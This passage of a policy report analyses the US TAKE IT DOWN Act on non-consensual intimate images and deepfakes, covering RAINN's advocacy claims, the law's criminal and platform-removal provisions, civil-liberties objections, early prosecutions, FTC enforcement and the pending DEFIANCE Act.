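The House passed the Senate's version, S. 146, on 28 April by 409 votes to 2. House leaders brought it up under suspension of the rules, which limits debate, allows no amendments from the floor and requires a two-thirds majority. Because the House did not change the Senate's text, the bill could go straight to the President. All 202 Democrats who voted supported it, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Monday, April 28th, 2025* (2025), so Clarke either changed her mind or did not vote.

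Both opponents were Republicans. Thomas Massie of Kentucky called the bill "a slippery slope, ripe for abuse, with unintended consequences". He worried that false reports would lead to censorship and that Trump would enforce the law selectively against critics, according to The Daily Dot's *Congress overwhelmingly passes bill criminalizing AI revenge videos*. Trump had given him some reason for the second worry in March, when he said he would use the bill for himself because "nobody gets treated worse online than I do". Civil-liberties groups had similar objections to the removal rule.

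Eric Burlison of Missouri thought the bill was redundant, because states already had laws against this conduct, and "constitutionally problematic", according to a statement from his office that Louzader reported in *Congressman Eric Burlison One of Two Reps to Vote Against*. Nearly all states did have some law on intimate images by then, but those laws varied, especially on deepfakes. His argument also did not address the duty to remove images, the part of the bill that victims at the roundtable had talked about most.

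Turkheimer called the result "a hard-fought victory". That description is fair, despite the 409 to 2 vote, if one counts Booker's objection and the collapse of the December package. Berkowitz called technology-enabled abuse "the next frontier in the fight against sexual violence" and thanked the First Lady for her "crucial support".

### How much influence RAINN had

RAINN's claim that it shaped the bill's language has the least evidence. RAINN has not identified any phrase or amendment it proposed, and the sponsors do not credit it with any in their statements. Any drafting must have happened before 13 February, since the House did not change the Senate's text. The best-documented changes before then were the committee's replacement text and the revisions that followed Booker's objection. Internet Works, a platform coalition, said it had worked with staff on the replacement text. The only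 addition Turkheimer is known to have publicly called for, a ban on creating the images, is not in the law.

RAINN may still have commented on drafts in private. Lobbyists often do, and RAINN reported being in contact with congressional staff. But without a draft, an email or a sponsor's account, nobody outside those conversations can tell whether RAINN suggested wording or only endorsed what Cruz's staff had written.

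RAINN's claim to have led the effort is stronger for 2024, when it appeared at the launch, testified in Dallas and organised the July letter. In 2025 it was one of several leading supporters. Turkheimer was the only speaker from a national advocacy organisation at the roundtable, which suggests that Cruz's office valued RAINN's support. But NCMEC and NCOSE supplied witnesses for the House hearing, NCMEC led the biggest letter, and Encode and ARI headed the one that RAINN signed in March.

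The other groups also publicized their work. In *TAKE IT DOWN Act Now Law!*, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) told its supporters that the law followed "two years of advocating", although the bill had been public for only eleven months. ARI pointed to its letters and petition. All these groups depend on supporters who like to hear that their help made a difference, so their claims are weaker evidence than credit from someone else.

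In its April release, RAINN gave others most of the credit for the House's decision, writing that the House "agreed to take up" the bill when the First Lady endorsed it and, with Cruz, brought House leaders together with survivors. This account is more believable than RAINN's claims about itself because it makes RAINN's role smaller. But RAINN had some reason to be generous, since it was waiting for the President to sign the bill and a federal contract provided almost half of its revenue.

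In June the White House went further, stating that the Act "could not have gotten through Congress" without the First Lady (White House 2025). That claim is hard to prove and probably too strong, because the Senate had already passed the bill twice before the roundtable and House leaders had been willing to include it in a larger package. Her endorsement more likely explains why the House acted so quickly. Marcel van der Watt, NCOSE's president, also gave her some of the credit when he said the law had "passed unusually fast".

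Cruz's chairmanship and the House leaders' support probably mattered more than any outside group. RAINN gave the sponsors a respected name and a witness who could speak about victims in general. That is enough to justify its later statement that it "helped pass" the law, but nothing RAINN has published suggests that the bill would have failed without it.

### The signing and RAINN's challenge to technology companies

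Trump signed the Act in the White House Rose Garden on 19 May. According to *‘Take it Down Act’ to combat online sexual exploitation signed into law* (Scanlon, 2025), he then had the First Lady sign it too, saying she deserved to, although her signature had no legal effect. RAINN representatives and four NCOSE staff attended. Delaney said that the law's passage "proves that survivors' voices can reshape federal law".

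The TAKE IT DOWN Act created the first general federal crime of publishing intimate images of adults without their consent, and the first federal duty on platforms to remove such images at a victim's request. RAINN's *TAKE IT DOWN Is Now Law* wrongly describes the Act as "the first-ever federal protections for survivors of tech-enabled sexual abuse". Congress had already given victims the right to sue over such images in 2022.

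The criminal part applied at once, but platforms had a year to set up their removal procedures. RAINN challenged all major platforms to act by 4 July, about six weeks after the signing. "So we're asking tech companies: what are you waiting for?" Berkowitz said. RAINN named Meta, Google, TikTok, X and Discord as companies with the resources to meet that deadline.

RAINN wanted clear tools for requesting removal, systems to prevent reposts, and "real-time accountability" for how platforms handled reports. Some of this went beyond the Act, which requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies after a valid request. Preventing reposts also means checking new uploads. Berkowitz argued that the task "isn't about building something new", and he was partly right, because Meta already supported two services that help people stop their images from spreading.

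Four of the five companies had endorsed the bill, so RAINN was asking them to do early what they had told Congress they supported. RAINN put public pressure on Google even though Google was one of its corporate partners. The July deadline had no legal force, and RAINN announced no penalty for missing it. It is unclear whether any of the five companies replied or met the deadline.

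## What the signed law punishes and requires

The signed Act, Public Law 119-12, makes it a crime to publish intimate images in certain circumstances and separately requires platforms to remove them on request. RAINN and the sponsors based their claim that the law was narrow on limits that apply almost entirely to the crime. The removal rule covers more images and has fewer safeguards.

### The crimes

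A digital forgery, the Act's term for a realistic computer-made or altered intimate image, must show an identifiable person. A face is enough to identify someone, and so is a birthmark or another recognisable feature. To convict a defendant of publishing a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

- the defendant knowingly published it through an online service
- the person depicted did not consent to its publication
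- the image does not show something the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern
- the defendant intended harm, or the publication caused psychological, financial, reputational or other harm

The harm requirement can be met without intent to harm. Someone who posts a fake as a joke can still commit the crime if the fake damages the victim's reputation. The Act defines consent as a voluntary and affirmative choice, free from force or deception. A woman who agrees to pose for a picture, or sends it to her boyfriend, has not by doing so agreed to its publication.

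For real images of adults, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the image came from a situation in which the person shown could reasonably expect privacy. This replaces the consent requirement. The other requirements are the same.

When an image shows a minor, prosecutors must prove that the defendant published it intending to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. They do not have to prove harm or a lack of consent. The Act excludes images that already count as child pornography or obscene depictions of child abuse, because older laws cover them, so for minors it will likely be used mainly against nude images that fall outside those laws.

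Publishing an image of an adult carries up to two years in prison, and publishing one of a minor up to three. Threatening to publish a real image carries the same maximum as publishing it. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a minor. Courts must also order anyone convicted of publishing to compensate the victim and forfeit any proceeds.

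The exceptions protect police work, court filings, medical and educational uses, and people who disclose an image in good faith to report it or get help. Another exception covers anyone who publishes an intimate image "of himself or herself". It is obviously meant to protect adults who post their own nudes, but it doesn't require the publisher to be alone in the picture. A man who posts a sex video of himself and his former girlfriend could try to use it as a defence. A court would probably resist that reading, since it would excuse a typical case of "revenge porn", but Congress could have prevented the argument by adding a few words.

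### How the law applies to one fake image

Suppose a man uses a nudify app to turn a colleague's staff photo into a realistic nude, then posts it on a public website without her consent. If it humiliates her, he has very likely committed a crime under the Act, since she never exposed herself in public and the picture has no news value.

A person who threatens to post an intimate deepfake of an adult faces up to 18 months in prison if he meant to intimidate, coerce or extort the victim or cause them distress. He is guilty even if he never carries out the threat.

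The law is least clear about sending the picture to one friend, because Congress did not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service points out that the word ordinarily means making something known to the public, so a court could decide that a private message doesn't count. One federal court has treated Twitter's direct messages as publishing, but under a different section of the Communications Act, and the appeals court upheld that decision on other grounds. If a judge finds the word ambiguous, the rule of lenity favours the defendant. This could be a serious gap, since a picture sent only to a woman's boss can hurt her as much as one posted on a public website.

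The Act does not punish someone for making a fake intimate image and keeping it to himself, although Turkheimer had called for a ban on creating such images.

An obvious cartoon of a real person naked isn't a digital forgery under the Act, because nobody would mistake it for a photograph. A realistic fake labelled "made with AI" is less clear. The test is how the image looks to a reasonable person "when viewed as a whole", and a defendant could argue that the whole includes the label. Victims would have good reason to object, since anyone could avoid prosecution by adding a caption if that argument succeeded.

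### Notice and removal

The removal rule applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host users' posts, and to sites that regularly publish NCII. It does not apply to email, broadband providers or most sites that choose their own content.

The person in the image, or someone authorised to act for them, must send the platform a signed written request with enough information to find the image, contact details, and a short statement that they believe in good faith the image is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove any known identical copies. It must also explain the procedure on its site in plain language.

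A person requesting removal does not have to show harm, and the removal requirement has no exception for matters of public concern. A politician could therefore ask a platform to remove a leaked picture that was lawful to post because of its news value.

The FTC can seek civil penalties from a platform that does not reasonably comply, and the Act extends the agency's power to nonprofit organisations, which it usually cannot regulate. The Act does not give victims a right to sue a platform that misses the deadline. They can complain to the FTC, which decides whether to act.

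The law protects a platform from lawsuits if it removes a picture in good faith because it appears unlawful, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. But the platform risks a penalty if it wrongly leaves a picture up, so removal is usually safer for it when a request is doubtful.

### How RAINN's summary differs from the text

The Act requires platforms to act within 48 hours of a "valid" request. RAINN describes this to the public as a "verified request", but the Act doesn't require victims or platforms to verify anyone's identity. This makes the procedure easier for victims, who might otherwise have to send identity documents to a "revenge porn" site, but it also makes false requests easier. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the Act gives platforms little guidance on what evidence to consider or how much to investigate when people disagree about consent.

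RAINN also describes the crime as knowingly "sharing" NCII, which suggests that sending a picture to one person is enough. That may be right, but the Act uses the word "publish", whose meaning is less certain. RAINN mentions removing "duplicates or reposts", while the Act covers only known identical copies. A cropped or recoloured version might not qualify, so the victim could have to make another request.

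RAINN's most misleading claim is that the Act "includes protections for journalistic, artistic, and lawful speech". The text has no express exemption for journalism or art. The public-concern requirement would protect much news reporting and some art from prosecution, at least when the person depicted is an adult, but the Act gives journalists and artists no comparable protection from removal requests.

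The law may not require platforms to remove fakes at all. The removal rule mentions only "intimate visual depictions", so it raises the same doubt as the 2022 right to sue. The Congressional Research Service thinks a court could limit the rule to real images.

The broader reading, which includes fakes, is more convincing. The Act's full name refers to "Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites and Networks", which would be a strange title for a law that let platforms leave deepfakes up. The government's advice site Military Consumer also says the law covers deepfakes. But official advice does not bind a court, and the narrower reading would exclude the kind of image that led Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani to go to Congress.

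### The civil-liberties objections

The best-known critics included two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which works on behalf of victims of image abuse, also objected, so victims' advocates were divided. The critics mainly opposed the removal rule.

Their first concern was that someone could falsely claim a lawful picture was non-consensual to silence a critic or a sex worker, and that a platform with 48 hours to decide might simply delete it. The good-faith statement offers some protection, but the Act sets no penalty for lying in it. The Act also gives the person who posted the picture no right to appeal, though a platform may choose to offer appeals.

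RAINN and the sponsors responded to free-speech concerns by citing the "knowing" requirement and the "reasonable person" test, which limit prosecutions but not removals. Cruz's comparison to copyright law doesn't resolve the concern about removals either, because copyright law allows appeals.

RAINN could have made the better argument that a wrongly deleted post can usually be restored, while an intimate picture can spread beyond anyone's control before an appeal is heard. That is a good reason to remove the picture first, but not to deny an appeal altogether. Congress could have kept the 48-hour deadline and let users challenge removals afterwards.

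Another concern was encryption, which Wyden had raised before the Senate vote in 2024. The Act exempts email but not private messaging, and the FTC lists messaging services among the platforms the Act covers. A court may well excuse a service that cannot read its users' messages, because the Act requires only "reasonable" compliance and covers only images "published" on a platform. But the company would have to make these arguments after the FTC had taken action against it. RAINN's summary of the Act does not address this problem.

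The critics also feared that the FTC would enforce the law selectively, pursuing platforms the administration disliked and ignoring those it favored. Trump's dismissal of two FTC commissioners and his remark about using the bill for himself made this fear reasonable. There has been too little enforcement so far to tell whether the critics were right.

### How the Act might fare in court

The criminal provisions are easier to defend under the Constitution than the removal rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, the highest courts of six states had upheld similar criminal laws by May 2025, mostly under strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for laws that restrict speech. The federal crimes share important features with those laws, including requiring knowing publication and exempting matters of public concern, but the state laws had no comparable removal rule.

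A platform could also argue that Section 230 still protects it from the FTC. Congress did not say how the two laws fit together. CDT thought a court's ruling on a platform's challenge was hard to predict because the Act's approach to liability was so new. If a court struck down the removal rule, the criminal provisions would still apply, because the Act states that its remaining provisions stay in force.

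No court was known to have ruled on whether the removal rule is constitutional by December 2026. In August an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-made child sexual abuse images at home if they show no real child, as Cole (2026) reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. That decision poses little threat to the TAKE IT DOWN Act because the Act punishes publication rather than possession and covers only identifiable people.

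### The first prosecutions

James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026. He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-made nude images, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio. He sent one woman's coworkers a fake video of her having sex with her father and demanded nude photos from victims' mothers. He also made sexual images using the faces of boys from his community.

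On 8 September a judge sentenced him to 15 years. The U.S. attorney credited "this new law" and called the sentence a warning to others, according to WHIO-TV's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment* (2026). But at least 13 of the 15 years must rest on older laws. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* lists two counts of cyberstalking, one of producing child abuse material and one of publishing digital forgeries. Only the last was under the Act, and its maximum was two years. The Act also could not apply to anything he published before 19 May 2025, and his harassment had begun the previous December.

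The case still gives some support to RAINN's argument for a federal crime. Ohio had no law specifically about deepfakes, according to Cole. Local police arrested Strahler in January 2025 on lesser charges, but after his release he kept harassing women until the FBI took over. But the case is poor evidence for Turkheimer's claim about deterrence, because warnings, an arrest and a protection order had all failed to stop him.

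Strahler's guilty plea also left hard questions about the Act unanswered. Beck reports that one victim could tell the images were fake because they looked glossy and the body wasn't hers. Had the case gone to trial, his lawyers might have argued that such images were not "indistinguishable" from real ones.

Two more cases may test the law. In May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against a 51-year-old man from New Jersey and a 20-year-old man from Texas. The older man allegedly posted fake sexual videos of famous women, including politicians, on a page with at least 2.1 million visits. He could argue that images of politicians are a matter of public concern, although a fake sex video contributes very little to public debate. The younger man allegedly published about 113 albums showing at least 50 women and girls, with some of the images made from high school yearbook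 photos.

In June the government announced that it had used the Act to seize two websites, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which hosted sexual fakes of famous women. French police arrested a man who allegedly helped run them. Closing the sites probably helped the women depicted more than individual removal requests would have.

### The FTC and the platforms

Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal procedure. The week before, the FTC's chairman wrote to remind 15 companies of the deadline, according to the FTC (2026). The 15 included all five companies that RAINN had challenged to act early, with Google addressed through its parent company, Alphabet. Match Group, which had paid RAINN for advice, also received a letter. On the day of the deadline, the FTC opened TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can report platforms that ignore removal requests or have no procedure.

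Within days the FTC warned 12 companies offering nudify tools, because they appeared to have no way for victims to request removal. It threatened penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The warnings were a sensible use of the Act, but the Act does not ban nudify tools, so the FTC told the companies to set up a removal procedure rather than to stop making fake nudes.

Before enforcement began, experts questioned whether the FTC had the resources and the right priorities to enforce the Act, according to CyberScoop's *Here’s how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act*. In September, the agency was still publicising its complaint site in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). By December, the FTC had filed no known lawsuit under the Act. That could mean most platforms are complying, or that the agency is slow or unwilling to sue. Figures on how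 many requests platforms receive, and how many they meet within 48 hours, would help show which explanation is right.

### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act would let deepfake victims sue without waiting for a prosecutor or the FTC to act. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, but the House had not voted by late November, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). Victims could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexual deepfake of them without consent, or who asked for one and received it. The man who made a nude of his colleague and kept it to himself would be liable, even though he committed no crime under TAKE IT DOWN. Labeling the image as fake would not protect him.

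Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. A victim could instead claim their actual losses and the defendant's profits, and would have at least ten years to sue. Victims could collect little from a penniless teenager or an anonymous account. The bill would still settle whether the 2022 right to sue covers deepfakes.

Some critics of TAKE IT DOWN also support the DEFIANCE Act. CDT endorsed it, and Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* argues that it is specific enough to avoid censorship. The bill targets the people who make and spread deepfakes and does not require platforms to decide within 48 hours whether a picture is lawful.

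Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her are online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a House vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). If the House does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, as Cruz and Klobuchar did with TAKE IT DOWN. RAINN backed the earlier version, lobbying on it and signing the December 2024 letter to House leaders. It has not been established whether RAINN has campaigned for the current one.
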